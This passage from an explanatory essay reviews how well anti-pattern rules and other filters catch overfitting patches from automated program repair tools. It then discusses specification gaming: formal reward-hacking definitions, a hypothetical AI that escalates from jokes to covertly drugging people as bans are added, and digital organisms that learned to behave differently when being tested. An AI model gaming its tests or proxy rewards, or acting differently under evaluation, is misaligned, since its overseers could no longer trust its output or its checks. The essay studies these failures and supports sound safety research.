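|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHP | 13 | 197 | 15 | 7.6% |
| All others | 11 | 2,558 | 8 | 0.3% |

One libtiff bug accounts for 2,003 of the 2,558 patches. Without that bug, 1.3% of the other programs' patches would be correct, still far below PHP's share. Long and Rinard attribute the difference to PHP's much larger test suite. For three PHP bugs, the suite rejected every wrong patch that SPR and Prophet tried.

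These figures are also optimistic, since they leave out the 45 bugs with no correct patch to find.

### A libtiff bug with 209 wrong patches in front

For the libtiff bug 5b02179, Liu had SPR search through 57,000 groups of edits. It found 239 patches that passed the tests. The only correct one came 210th, after 209 overfitting patches.

Liu's rules removed 46 of the 209 wrong patches ranked ahead of the correct one, so the correct patch moved from position 210 to 164. At five minutes per patch, a developer who reads them in order would reach it almost four hours sooner. But SPR normally stops at the first patch that passes the tests, and that patch is wrong with or without the rules.

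Adding more rules of the same quality would remove wrong patches slowly. Liu's rules left 78% of the wrong patches in place. If each new set of rules also left 78% of what remained, it would take 22 sets to reduce 209 wrong patches to fewer than one (209 × 0.78²² ≈ 0.9). Later sets would probably remove a smaller share, since people tend to write rules for the most common forms first.

### How much the rules would have to remove

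Suppose that *w* wrong patches come before the first correct one, and that the rules reject a fraction *f* of them without rejecting the correct patch. The number still in front is

(1 − *f*) × *w*.

A tool that stops at its first passing patch returns the correct one only if the rules remove every wrong patch that would pass before it. If there are 209 such wrong patches, rules that remove 99% of them still leave two, and the tool returns one of those. A single wrong patch in an unforeseen form is enough to cancel the rules' benefit for that bug.

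The percentages of removed patches that researchers report are weak evidence of correctness. Removing 90% of the wrong patches leaves a developer who reads the whole list with much less to read, but it may make no difference to one who sees only the first patch.

The condition is less strict if the order of the patches is unknown. Suppose a space contains *c* correct and *w* wrong passing patches in random order, so the odds that the first is correct are *c* to *w*. If the rules reject a fraction *f* of the wrong patches and a fraction *g* of the correct ones, then

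new odds = old odds × (1 − *g*) / (1 − *f*).

Rules that reject half the wrong patches and no correct ones double the odds that a surviving patch is correct. If they reject the same share of both, the odds stay the same. When the space contains only one correct patch, *g* is either 0 or 1, and rejecting that patch reduces the odds to zero.

For an even chance that the first patch is correct, with no correct patch rejected, the rules must leave at most as many wrong patches as correct ones:

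*f* ≥ 1 − *c*/*w*.

By Long and Rinard's counts, rules would have to remove about 92% of the wrong patches for PHP and 99.7% for the other programs before a patch picked at random was as likely to be correct as wrong. Liu's rules removed 22% for bug 5b02179. Removing that share would raise the chance of picking a correct patch from 7.6% to 9.6% for PHP and from 0.3% to 0.4% for the other programs. These figures are rough because they treat the patches for many bugs as one pool.

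Real tools search in a chosen order, and a good order can put a correct patch ahead of wrong ones that the rules don't remove. Long and Rinard considered a developer who reads up to ten patches per bug and stops at a correct one. For the 11 bugs outside PHP, this developer would find a correct patch for four bugs in SPR's order and five in Prophet's. In random order, the expected number was 2.7 for SPR's patches and 2.1 for Prophet's. Order mattered less for PHP, with 10 bugs in SPR's order and an expected 9.1 in random order, because the tests had already removed most of the wrong patches.

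### When the repair space has no correct patch

If *c* is zero, the odds stay zero no matter which patches the rules remove. The best outcome is then for the tool to return nothing, which happens only if the rules reject every wrong patch that passes the tests.

Usually, the repair space contains no correct patch. SPR's standard space lacks one for 50 of the 69 bugs. SPR returned a wrong patch for 27 bugs, and Long and Rinard found that for seven of them the space also contained a correct patch, which the wrong one had blocked. For the other 20 or so, the space contained no correct patch.

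Even perfect rules, which would reject every wrong patch and no correct one, could raise the number of bugs SPR fixes correctly from 11 to at most 19. Their larger effect would be to make SPR return no patch for about 20 bugs that it now patches wrongly. The actual rules left only one of SPR's 71 patched bugs without a patch.

A larger repair space can contain correct patches for more bugs, but it also adds wrong patches and takes longer to search. In the largest space that Long and Rinard tried, 24 bugs had a correct patch, five more than in the standard space. Yet SPR's first patch was correct for seven bugs, down from 11 in the standard space. For nine of the other bugs, SPR found a wrong patch before the correct one, and for the remaining eight it found no patch that passed the tests within 12 hours. The number of bugs for which Prophet's first patch was correct fell from 15 to six.

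Rules could help with both problems, because they remove wrong patches and save the time spent testing them. But enlarging the search space adds far more edits than the rules remove. For the programs other than PHP, the average number of edits to consider rose from about 46,000 in the standard space to 574,000 in the largest, counting each edit with a blank condition once. The seven rules removed 28% of SPR's candidates on average. At that rate, the largest space would still contain about 413,000 edits, nine times as many as the standard space without any rules.

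## How the rules perform on other languages and tools

According to *Validation of Automatically Generated Patches*, Tan and colleagues claimed that their seven rules work for any programming language, bug or repair tool. Their own experiments covered only C programs and two tools. Other researchers later tried the rules on Java, mostly on patches for the Defects4J benchmark. Because the rules were written for C, applying them to Java takes some interpretation. Java has no `goto`, for example, and the rules do not mention exceptions, which Java functions often throw to report errors. Throwing an exception ends the function much as a `return` does.

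### Comparing executions instead of forms

In *Identifying Patch Correctness in Test-Based Program Repair*, Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2018) collected 139 patches for Defects4J bugs, 110 wrong and 29 correct. The patches came from five tools: jGenProg and jKali, the Java versions of GenProg and Kali; Nopol, which works out missing conditions from test runs; HDRepair, which uses the history of human fixes to guide its search; and ACS. The researchers compared each patch with the seven rules by hand. The rules rejected 27 of the wrong patches (25%) and one correct patch.

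They also tested their own filter, PATCH-SIM, which ignores a patch's form and compares how the program runs before and after the patch. A correct patch should change what happens in the failing tests and leave the passing tests mostly alone. PATCH-SIM records each run as a sequence of executed statements and measures how far two sequences *a* and *b* differ:

distance(*a*, *b*) = 1 − (length of their longest common subsequence) / (length of the longer sequence).

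The longest common subsequence is the longest sequence one can get from both *a* and *b* by deleting items. Identical runs have a distance of 0, and runs with no statement in common have a distance of 1.

PATCH-SIM also generates new test inputs, because the existing tests may exercise too little of the program. These inputs have no specified correct output, so PATCH-SIM estimates whether each one triggers the bug. It finds the existing test whose run on the unpatched program is most similar and gives the new input the same label, passing or failing. It then runs every test with and without the patch. It rejects the patch if any passing test's run changes by 0.25 or more, or if the largest change in a passing test is at least as large as the average change in the failing tests.

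Among the 139 patches, the correct ones changed the passing tests by 0.02 on average and the failing tests by 0.19, while the wrong ones changed them by 0.25 and 0.33. PATCH-SIM rejected 62 of the 110 wrong patches (56%) and none of the correct ones.

PATCH-SIM caught more than twice as many wrong patches as the rules, but it missed 14 of the 27 that the rules caught. Rejecting every patch that either filter rejects would have removed 76 of the 110 wrong patches, along with one correct patch.

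The withdrawal function shows how PATCH-SIM can accept a bad patch that the rules reject. Suppose a tool deletes `return balance;`, and PATCH-SIM generates a test that withdraws 500 from a balance of 100. On the unpatched program, this test runs the same two statements as the failing test, so PATCH-SIM labels it as failing, which means a correct patch should change its run. The deletion changes that run and leaves ordinary withdrawals unchanged, so PATCH-SIM would accept the patch, although it lets people overdraw their accounts.

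By contrast, PATCH-SIM can detect a Nopol patch that breaks none of the seven rules. The patch was for a text-processing function that crashed when a list contained a missing element. It made the function skip an entire loop unless the parameter `repeat` was true. This condition is test-specific because `repeat` happened to be true in every passing test and false in every failing one. PATCH-SIM can detect the patch by generating an input with complete lists and `repeat` set to false. The unpatched program runs through the loop on that input, as it does in a passing test, but the patched program skips the loop.

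These results rest on fewer than 139 independent cases. Ghanbari's *Validation of Automatically Generated Patches* reports 11 pairs of duplicates among the patches, and another 64 that shared a line or a method with other patches. PATCH-SIM is much slower than the rules, usually taking five to ten minutes per patch. When Xiong and colleagues ran it on 194 patches by developers, it rejected 16 (8%) because they changed which statements the passing tests ran.

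### Effects on ranked lists and on the search

Some repair tools return a list of patches, with the most promising first. A filter can help by removing wrong patches ranked above a correct one. In *Validation of Automatically Generated Patches*, Ghanbari measured this effect with three tools on 395 Defects4J bugs. PraPR makes small changes to the compiled program and is fast enough to test every candidate in its repair space. SimFix reuses similar code from the same program, and CapGen uses the surrounding code to select small edits.

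With the rules, PraPR ranked 27.8% more correct patches first, but the rules removed up to 9.3% of its correct patches. Ghanbari then improved PraPR's ranking by using data on past fixes to break ties. With this better ranking, the rules put only 8.3% more correct patches first, while the loss stayed the same. The rules brought no gain for SimFix or CapGen, and removed three of SimFix's correct patches and one of CapGen's.

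Percentages like these can come from very few patches. An increase from 18 to 23 is 27.8%, and a loss of 4 out of 43 is 9.3%. The pattern is still what one would expect, because a tool that ranks its patches well places few wrong ones ahead of the correct one. The rules can't help much in that case, but they can still reject the correct patch.

Ghanbari applied the rules to finished lists of patches, whereas Wu (2020), in *Anti-patterns for Java Automated Program Repair Tools*, built three of them into the search in jGenProg2, another Java version of GenProg. These were the rules on control statements, early exits and trivial conditions. On 14 bugs, the number of plausible patches fell from 67 to 29, and the number of correct ones stayed at one.

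Three bugs account for most of the drop, and one of them went from 16 patches to none. In all, three bugs that previously had only wrong patches ended up with no patches, and nine others still had only wrong ones. The experiment had only one correct patch, so Wu's results are weak evidence of how often the rules would reject a correct one.

The results on search time are more informative. Tan and colleagues timed only bugs for which the tool found the same patch with and without the rules. Wu timed all 14 bugs, and the search was faster with the rules for every one, by 22.6% on average. This is some evidence against the worry that rules lengthen the search, although jGenProg2 searches at random and Wu recorded only one successful run per bug.

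Wu had also read patches from three other Java tools to see whether the forbidden forms occurred there. They did, but each tool had its own. LSRepair looks for replacement code at the level of whole methods, and 65% of its 484 patches deleted an `if` statement. CapGen's 219 patches deleted no control statements, but about 12% contained a trivial condition. SimFix had a few conditions that are always false, including this one:

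```java
- for (int k = 0; k < 4; k += step) {
+ for (int k = 0; k < 0; k += step) {
```

The loop never runs. Wu's version of the rule checks loop conditions too, unlike the one in the modified SPR.

### Recall by type of tool

Wang, Wen and colleagues (2020) ran a much broader test in *Automated Patch Correctness Assessment*. They gathered 902 plausible patches that 21 tools had produced for 202 Defects4J bugs. They ran extra tests on the patches that earlier researchers had labelled correct and found 12 that were incorrect, which left 248 correct patches and 654 overfitting ones. They then applied the seven rules by hand.

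The rules rejected 219 overfitting patches and 37 correct ones, so their precision was 85.6%. Their recall, the share of overfitting patches that they caught, was 33.5%. The precision was only about 13 percentage points higher than a filter that rejected patches at random would have had, because 72.5% of all the patches were overfitting.

A developer cares more about the patches that are left. The rules kept 646 patches, of which 211 were correct, so the correct share rose only from 27.5% to 32.7%. The rules rejected 33.5% of the overfitting patches and 14.9% of the correct ones, which raised the odds that a patch was correct by a factor of about 1.3. Only five of the seven rules rejected any overfitting patches, and each of those five also rejected correct ones.

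The results varied widely between types of tool. The counts in this table are calculated from the published percentages.

| Type of tool | Overfitting patches | Caught by the rules | Recall | Correct patches rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heuristic search | 322 | 156 | 48% | 10 |
| Constraint-based | 116 | 43 | 37% | 20 |
| Template-based | 160 | 16 | 10% | 7 |
| Learned | 56 | 4 | 7% | 0 |

Recall is highest for heuristic search, probably because this group includes Java versions of GenProg, RSRepair and Kali. Tan and colleagues derived most of their rules from GenProg's patches, and the rules forbid nearly all of Kali's edits.

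Constraint-based tools, such as Nopol and ACS, work out what a missing expression must evaluate to and then build one that fits. This can produce a trivial condition, as in an overfitting patch by ACS:

```java
- } else if (minRatioPositions.size() > 1) {
+ } else if (minRatioPositions.size() > 1
+         && !(minRatioPositions.size() > 0)) {
```

A condition that requires a list to have more than one element and also to be empty is never true, so the branch never runs. The written rule forbids this condition, but a program that matches only fixed forms such as `&& !(1)` would miss it. Constraint-based tools also produced more than half of the correct patches that the rules rejected. Early exits may explain many of these rejections, since ACS often repairs a boundary case by inserting a `return` or an exception that runs only when a new condition holds.

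Templates come from human fixes, which rarely delete code or return early, so wrong patches built from templates tend to look like ordinary fixes. For instance, one overfitting patch from TBar changed `ch == 'y'` to `ch <= 'y'`, and none of the seven rules covers changed operators.

The learned category contains a single tool, SequenceR, a neural network that generates patches directly. Wang and colleagues say the rules have low recall on its patches because such a tool seldom makes the kinds of edit they describe. The 7% recall is a rough estimate, since it rests on only 56 overfitting patches from one tool. But recall is also low for template-based tools, where the estimate rests on 160 patches from five tools. The rules catch a smaller share of wrong patches as tools move from crude edits to imitating human fixes.

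PATCH-SIM also did worse on this larger collection. It gave a result for 878 of the patches and rejected 249 of 641 overfitting ones (39%), but also 51 of 237 correct ones (22%). Removing the rejected patches raised the share of correct ones from 27.0% to 32.2%, about as much as the rules did. The set-up did not cause the worse performance, since PATCH-SIM gave a different result for only one of the 24 correct patches that appeared in both studies.

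The main cause was how PATCH-SIM labelled new test inputs. In one program, a function failed when it received a missing value, and a correct patch added a check for this. The developers' failing test called the function with both normal and missing values. PATCH-SIM generated an input with only a missing value, and the resulting run differed so much from the failing test's run that PATCH-SIM wrongly labelled the input as passing. The correct patch then changed the run on this input by 0.53, above the limit of 0.25, so PATCH-SIM rejected it.

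### All the patches in one repair space

Most tools in these collections stop at their first plausible patch, so the collections contain few of the patches the tools could have produced. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Attention*, avoided this by running PraPR on 796 bugs from the old and new versions of Defects4J and keeping every plausible patch. They obtained 1,988 patches, of which only 83 were correct.

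The rules were applied to PraPR by checking which of its kinds of edit match a rule, and only four of the seven rules had a match. The rules rejected 361 of the 1,905 overfitting patches (19%) and 28 of the 83 correct ones (34%), which lowered the share of correct patches from 4.2% to 3.4%.

On the PraPR patches, the precision was 92.8%, higher than on the patches from 21 tools. But rejecting PraPR patches at random would have given a precision of about 95.8%, because that share of them was overfitting.

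The table compares the rules with PATCH-SIM on the three collections. PATCH-SIM could process only part of the two larger ones.

| Patches | Filter | Wrong patches rejected | Correct patches rejected | Correct share before | Correct share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 139 from five tools | Seven rules | 25% | 3% | 20.9% | 25.2% |
| 139 from five tools | PATCH-SIM | 56% | 0% | 20.9% | 37.7% |
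| 902 from 21 tools | Seven rules | 33% | 15% | 27.5% | 32.7% |
| 878 of the 902 | PATCH-SIM | 39% | 22% | 27.0% | 32.2% |
| 1,988 from PraPR | Seven rules | 19% | 34% | 4.2% | 3.4% |
| 503 of the 1,988 | PATCH-SIM | 43% | 30% | 2.0% | 2.4% |

PATCH-SIM's last figure for correct patches is unreliable, because the 503 patches included only ten correct ones.

Yang and colleagues explain the rules' poor result by PraPR's simple edits. Its correct patches often look crude, for instance because they replace part of a condition with `false`, and the rules mistake them for wrong ones. Its wrong patches can be very subtle. One of them changed a single line in a program that draws charts:

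```java
- double b = calculateBottomInset(h);
+ double b = h;
```

After the patch, the program no longer calculates the margin at the bottom of the chart. The rules allow this because the patch removes the calculation from inside an assignment without deleting any statement.

The results probably also depend on how the researchers translated the rules. On the 395 bugs in the older version of Defects4J, Yang and colleagues found that the rules rejected 10 of PraPR's 47 correct patches, or 21%. Ghanbari, using the same tool and bugs, had reported a loss of at most 9.3%. On the newer bugs, the rules rejected 18 of 36 correct patches, so the older benchmark may also have made them look safer than they are.

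### Generated tests and other filters

Finding a test that a patch fails is a more direct way to show that the patch is wrong. Ye, Martinez and Monperrus (2019), in *Automated Patch Assessment for Program Repair at Scale*, generated almost 4.5 million tests from the developers' fixed programs. Each test records what the fixed program does on some input, and a patch counts as overfitting if it behaves differently. The tests caught 274 (72%) of the 381 patches that earlier researchers had judged overfitting. They also rejected 6 (2.3%) of the 257 correct patches, in some cases because a test used an input the function was never meant to receive.

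These tests are far more accurate than the rules, but they require the correct fix. Researchers can use them to evaluate a repair tool afterwards, but a developer can't use them on a bug that hasn't been fixed yet.

Opad filters patches without using the correct fix. It generates inputs from the faulty program and rejects a patch only if the patched program crashes or misuses memory in a new way. In its original C experiments, it removed over 75% of the overfitting patches, according to *Validation of Automatically Generated Patches*. When Wang and colleagues adapted it to Java, it caught only 10% to 14%, depending on how they generated the inputs, though it rejected no correct patches. Java prevents most memory errors by design, so Opad has much less to detect. Opad would also accept the deletion in the withdrawal function, since a balance of minus 400 is wrong but doesn't cause a crash.

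Filters that learn from past patches also have trouble with new tools. One of them, ODS, describes each patch by 202 features of the code. Of the patches it kept from the collection of 902, 84% were correct. Of those it kept from PraPR's patches for the same version of Defects4J, 6% were correct. The drop is partly due to the small number of correct patches in the PraPR set, but ODS also rejected 70% of the correct ones there, compared with 27% in the first collection. Yang and colleagues found that it also rejected more than 40% of the developers' own fixes.

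Other filters assume that a correct patch resembles the original code more closely than a wrong one. Yang and colleagues ranked PraPR's patches with three methods of this kind. Bugs with both correct and overfitting patches had 9.6 patches on average, and the best of the three methods put the first correct one between sixth and seventh place. In a random order, a single correct patch would come between fifth and sixth place on average, so these methods did worse than chance. When the researchers instead ranked the patches by how predictable they were to a language model trained on code, the first correct one came fourth on average.

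Chance turns out to be hard to beat in general. Williams, Avraam and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling Practical Shortcomings of Patch Overfitting Detection Techniques*, compared six filters with a developer who reads a bug's patches in random order. If a bug has *N* plausible patches, *K* of them correct, and the developer reads *n*, the probability of seeing at least one correct patch is

1 − C(*N* − *K*, *n*) / C(*N*, *n*),

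where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. With four patches and one correct, for example, reading two gives a probability of 1 − 3/6, or 50%. Williams and colleagues used this formula to work out how many patches the developer must read to be 85% or 95% sure of seeing a correct one. They compared this with the number left to read before the first correct patch when a filter had done its work.

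Random reading beat each of the six filters in 71% to 96% of cases. The small number of patches per bug helps to explain this. In an earlier experiment that Williams and colleagues cite, a tool produced a median of only two different patches per bug. If one of two patches is correct, a filter can save the developer from reading one patch at most, and if it rejects the correct one, the developer is left with no correct patch. A filter can help more when the list of patches is long, as it often is for PraPR.

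### Patches written by language models

Many recent repair tools use large language models, which write patches as text instead of choosing from a fixed set of edits. SequenceR's results suggest that the rules would catch few of these tools' wrong patches, but SequenceR is a much older system.

Newer models' mistakes are better evidence. Cai, Liu and colleagues (*Better Understanding, Better Fixes?*, 2026) had three models, including GPT-5, repair 832 Defects4J bugs. Between 21.0% and 55.9% of the patches passed the developers' tests, depending on the model and the task. The researchers read 812 of the repairs, including some that had failed the tests, and found that 72.7% were not faithful to the evidence about the bug. In 45.9% of these faulty repairs, the model had mistaken the cause of the bug, and in 18.5% it had chosen the wrong kind of repair. Some of the faulty repairs passed every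 available test.

The seven rules are poorly suited to these mistakes, because a patch that changes the wrong part of a program can look like an ordinary fix.

*Adversarial Testing of Automated Program Repair Agents for Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) tested other hand-written rules on patches from repair agents, which are language models that can explore a program and run its tests. The study used static analysis tools, which search code for known kinds of flaw, to check patches with injected security flaws. The tools were not effective, and a major reason was that their rules did not cover many of the flaws. These rules concern security and not overfitting, but like the seven rules, they detect only the forms that someone has described in advance.

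The researchers then gave a language model the patch and the static analysis findings, and asked whether the patch made the program less secure. The model did better than the static analysis alone, but its average accuracy was only 55.4%, where guessing would give about 50%.

A language model can also judge whether a patch fixes the bug properly. In *Towards a Human-in-the-Loop Framework for Reliable Patch Evaluation Using an LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), the model checked patches against a written list of requirements for each bug. It rejected 219 (43.5%) of the 504 patches that had passed the tests for reproducing the bug. For 26.6% of the rejections, it gave as a reason that the patch did not address the root cause. Rules about the form of an edit cannot check this, because it depends on what caused the bug.

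But the judge also made mistakes. It rejected five patches, citing compilation errors, although they had passed the tests and so must have compiled. Without a reliable count of the judge's mistakes, the 43.5% can't be read as the share of patches that were wrong.

Examples can make such a judge more accurate. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CL4SE*, showed five language models examples of correct and overfitting patches before asking them whether patches were correct. The examples improved the result of one model, DeepSeek-V3, by 30%.

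## The general argument for forbidding known exploits

Anyone who scores solutions automatically can keep a list of forbidden exploits, whether the solutions are patches, robot designs or game strategies. Tan and colleagues claim little more for their list than better hints for developers. A bolder claim is that such a list protects against specification gaming, so that the solutions an optimizer returns are mostly good. An optimizer here means any process that searches for solutions with a high score. The bolder claim needs five premises:

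1. The exploits take only a few forms.
2. A rule can recognize those forms.
3. Good solutions rarely have them.
4. Most of the solutions that remain are good.
5. The optimizer does not shift to new forms.

Rules can remove exploits that take only a few recognizable forms, and they do little harm if good solutions rarely take those forms. But the optimizer's output then depends on which candidates remain and how it chooses among them, and the rules for repair tools mostly fell short on these two points.

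### Forms that a rule can recognize

Exploits often look alike because they have the same cause. If the tests cover only part of a program, almost any edit that disables the rest will pass, and a simple tool can disable code in only a few ways. Optimizers also tend to find simple exploits first. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) collects 32 stories from researchers who evolve programs or simulated creatures by copying, mutating and selecting them. In it, Lehman, Clune and colleagues note that exploiting a loophole in the score is often simpler than doing the intended task.

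When researchers used GenProg to repair a faulty sorting program, the tests checked only whether the output was in order, so GenProg made the program return an empty list. In another experiment, the score compared each program's output with a file that held the correct output. One candidate deleted the file, and the scoring function then gave every candidate a perfect score. In a third project, a limit on processor time led to programs that slept forever, since sleeping uses no processor time. The researchers ended all three exploits by changing the score or forbidding the behaviour, and eventually got properly repaired programs.

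These successes are a reason to keep a list, but the three exploits have no form in common. A list also tends to be specific to the optimizer whose exploits it records. The seven rules, for instance, worked much better on tools like GenProg than on template-based ones.

People can apply a rule about form without knowing what a program is for. But they sum up exploits in simple words that cover complicated sets. Eliezer Yudkowsky's Arbital article *Nearest unblocked strategy* gives the example of "poisonous", a single word for a set of molecules with a very irregular boundary. "Removes functionality" is a similar description, since a patch could remove one line from the withdrawal function in at least five ways.

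A companion article, Arbital's *Patch resistance*, compares this to an old problem in AI. Burglars and earthquakes can both set off a burglar alarm, so an alarm suggests a burglar unless there has just been an earthquake. Researchers who tried to write this reasoning as logical rules had to keep adding exceptions. Later causal models represented both causes directly, and the exceptions followed from the calculation. A growing list of special cases can therefore be a sign that the rules use the wrong terms. For patches, the right terms would describe what the program is meant to do, which the tests specify only partly.

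Correct patches seldom took the forbidden forms in the sample that the rules were based on, but they did so more often in some later collections. The same act can be an exploit in one situation and legitimate in another. Yudkowsky imagines programmers who forbid an AI system to drug people against their will, then have to adjust the rule so that the system doesn't try to shut down good psychiatric hospitals.

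### When a score is safe to optimize

Once the rules have removed the known exploits, the score has to be a safe guide among the solutions that remain. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, study when this is the case for reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to act so as to earn rewards. The optimizer works with a proxy reward, which stands in for the true reward, meaning what the designers actually want. A policy is a complete plan for how the system acts in each situation. The proxy is hackable on a set of policies if the set contains two policies A and B with

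proxy(A) > proxy(B) and true(A) < true(B).

An optimizer that switches from B to A therefore raises the proxy reward and lowers the true one. If the set contains no such pair, the proxy is unhackable.

In one of their examples, a robot earns a reward only for cleaning the attic, although its owner values the attic, the bedroom and the kitchen equally. The proxy is hackable because the robot earns more for cleaning the attic alone than for cleaning both other rooms. If the robot has time for at most one room, the same proxy is unhackable, because no single room is worth more to the owner than the attic.

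Whether a score is safe therefore depends on the set of allowed policies, and a list of forbidden exploits is an attempt to shrink an unsafe set to a safe one. In the case of the withdrawal function, each version of the program is a policy, and the number of tests passed is the proxy. The true reward can be the number of correct results on four withdrawals: the two tests (30 from 100 and 100 from 100) and two that the function should refuse (500 from 100 and 100 from 50).

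| Version of the program | Tests passed (of 2) | Correct results (of 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Unrepaired | 1 | 3 |
| `return balance;` deleted | 2 | 2 |
| `&& !(amount == 100)` added | 2 | 3 |
| `>=` changed to `>` | 2 | 4 |

The proxy is hackable on this set because the deletion passes more tests than the unrepaired program but gives fewer correct results. The seven rules forbid the deletion. The proxy is unhackable on the three remaining versions because none of them passes more tests than another while giving fewer correct results.

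This gain is real but limited, because the test-specific condition `amount == 100` passes as many tests as the right fix. Ties don't count as hacking, so a tool can still return the wrong patch. The proxy also becomes hackable again if the tool can add `&& amount < 0`, which no rule forbids and which has the same effect as the deletion on these four withdrawals. The same happens if refusing an overdraft counts double, because the unrepaired program then scores 5 and the test-specific patch only 4.

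Skalse and colleagues prove that for any finite set of policies and any true reward, there is an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor a copy of the true ranking. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects a minor oversight in this theorem, which fails in some special cases, such as a set of two policies. A repair space is finite, so such a proxy should exist for almost any bug. But the theorem doesn't imply that the developers' test suite is one.

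The result is much worse for systems that can act at random and vary their probabilities continuously. Unless one of the two rewards is constant, a proxy is then unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does. For example, with the three versions left by the rules, a system that tosses a coin between the unrepaired program and the right fix passes 1.5 tests and gives 3.5 correct results on average. The test-specific patch passes more tests (2) but gives fewer correct results (3), so the proxy is hackable once the system can mix programs. Forbidding some actions doesn't avoid this problem if the system can still vary the probabilities of several others. The theorem doesn't apply to repair tools, because they return a single program, but many learning systems work by adjusting probabilities.

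Skalse and colleagues conclude that designers have to prevent hacking by limiting the possible policies or the optimization, unless they give up optimizing rewards. They concede that their definition is strict, since a proxy counts as hackable even if no realistic search would move from the better policy to the worse one. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) instead compares the optimized policy with a base policy and counts the result as hacking only if the optimized policy earns less true reward. If the base is the unrepaired program, the deletion would be hacking by this standard, but the test-specific patch would not, because it gives three correct results, the same number as the base.

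### The nearest unblocked strategy

Yudkowsky's article argues that if an optimizer favours some solution X and its designers forbid everything they recognize as X, the next-best solution may be the one most similar to X that the ban doesn't cover.

His example is an AI system whose goal is to make people happy. It starts by telling jokes and helping with chores. As it becomes more capable, it plans to give people heroin, so its programmers add a large penalty for that. It then switches to cocaine, and once the penalty covers the known drugs, it plans to invent a new one. The programmers forbid it to give people any drug by force, so it plans to build a separate machine that will. After further bans, it plans to pay humans to give the drug, and then to advertise heroin so that people take it voluntarily. Each ban works until the system becomes capable of something the programmers hadn't considered.

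Yudkowsky expects this pattern under three conditions. The search must be able to find a similar solution that satisfies the same criterion. The domain must be too rich for anyone to be sure they have described every solution similar to a forbidden one. And the designers must lack a complete definition of success. Bans can work in tic-tac-toe, where a person can check every square and confirm that none works almost like the centre. Chess is too complicated for that, but designers can give a program an exact definition of winning, so they don't need an endless series of bans to identify good play.

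Program repair largely meets these conditions, except that the next patch found need not be the one closest to the forbidden patch. After a rejection, AE continues through its list of edits, which for the crash in `find` led to a patch in a different function. A ban can therefore move a simple search far from the forbidden patch, sometimes to a better one.

Yudkowsky would rather have AI systems choose from kinds of action that people have approved than from everything people have not yet forbidden. Repair templates apply this idea to patches. In a comment on the article, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano agreed that maximizing a goal while penalizing some bad solutions "looks totally doomed", but he was less sure that the problem would matter in practice, because he doubted that reasonable people would build advanced systems that way. A repair tool with anti-patterns is built this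 way, although its search is far weaker than the ones they were discussing.

### Ofria's digital organisms

The computer scientist Charles Ofria encountered shifting exploits in populations of digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves with occasional errors. Organisms that performed certain tasks ran their code faster and so replicated faster. Ofria wanted to study how populations become robust against harmful mutations, and rising replication rates would have obscured this. Lehman and colleagues describe his three attempts to keep the rates from rising.

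Ofria first had the system pause at every mutation and measure the mutant's replication rate in a separate test environment. If the mutant replicated faster than its parent, the system deleted it. Replication rates stayed constant for a while, then began to rise. Ofria discovered that the test environment always supplied the same inputs. Some organisms had evolved to stop replicating when they received those inputs, so they passed the test and replicated quickly elsewhere. Any mutant that happened to stop during the test survived the screening and left more descendants, so this behavior could evolve without foresight.

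Ofria then drew the test inputs from the same random distribution as the inputs in the normal environment. This helped, but the rates still rose because organisms evolved to perform the useful tasks only some of the time. An organism that did so half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test and could benefit from the task afterwards. Repeating the test would not have solved this problem, because an organism that performed the task 5% of the time would still have about a 60% chance of passing ten tests in a row.

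The third attempt worked. During the experiment, Ofria tracked replication rates along each line of descent and removed any organism that would have replicated faster than its ancestors.

Ofria's original test already measured behaviour, which should be harder to evade than a rule about the form of the code. It failed first because organisms could distinguish the test environment from the rest of their lives, and then because it took only a small sample. The final method measured the unwanted result where it occurred, so it no longer mattered how an organism produced it. This was possible because Ofria could measure replication directly. For a patch, developers would have to measure directly whether the program does what it is meant to do, and if they could do that, they would need neither the rules nor the tests.

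### How hard the optimizer searches

Evolution kept trying new variants for as long as Ofria's experiment ran. Many optimizers are weaker, and a list of forbidden exploits can be enough to stop them. AE, for example, tries only single edits from a finite set. If the rules forbid every wrong edit in that set that passes the tests, AE will never return an exploit for that bug. A list also takes little compute to apply, and a person can read it and see why a solution was rejected.

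Even an incomplete list of forbidden exploits makes it harder to game the tests. Suppose the search can't reach a correct solution, and each candidate independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being an exploit that passes every test. An optimizer that tries 1,000 candidates then has a 63% chance of finding an exploit. Rules that remove nine in ten exploits lower this to about 10%, but it rises back to 63% if the optimizer tries ten times as many candidates.

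The danger is greater when the optimizer looks for the highest score instead of stopping at the first solution that passes. Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026), in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, analyse a system that draws *N* random candidates, discards those that a filter rejects, and returns the highest-scoring one that is left. Let *q* be the probability that a candidate is bad, passes the filter and outscores every acceptable candidate the system could draw. The system then returns a bad candidate with a probability of at least

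1 − (1 − *q*)^*N*.

For *q* = 1%, this is about 63% with 100 candidates and 99% with 500.

They illustrate this with an artificial problem in which 39% of candidates are good and pass the filter, 1% are bad and pass, and the filter correctly rejects the other 60%. The bad candidates' scores have larger random errors, so a few of them score very high. With a single candidate, 2.3% of the results the system returns are bad. With 8,192 candidates, that rises to 99.96%, and the average true reward falls from about 0.79 to 0.20. Picking at random among the accepted candidates keeps the rate of bad ones near its original level.

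In this example, a strong optimizer almost always returns a bad solution, even though 39 of every 40 solutions that pass the filter are good. This happens only if the bad solutions have higher scores. When Wachi and colleagues tested a language model, the rate of bad choices rose under one scoring model and fell under another. Repair tools that stop at the first passing patch avoid this amplification because all plausible patches have the same score.

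The calculation also assumes that the system draws its candidates independently. Wachi and colleagues suspect that a search guided by earlier scores could amplify errors more strongly, but they have not shown this. Ofria's organisms evolved through this kind of search, since each generation descended from organisms that had passed the test.

The other remedy Skalse and colleagues propose is to limit the search. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that, under fairly general conditions, stronger optimization of a proxy either raises the true reward throughout, lowers it throughout, or raises it up to a single turning point, after which hacking sets in. In the last case, designers could try to stop at the turning point, but finding it requires a way to estimate the true reward.

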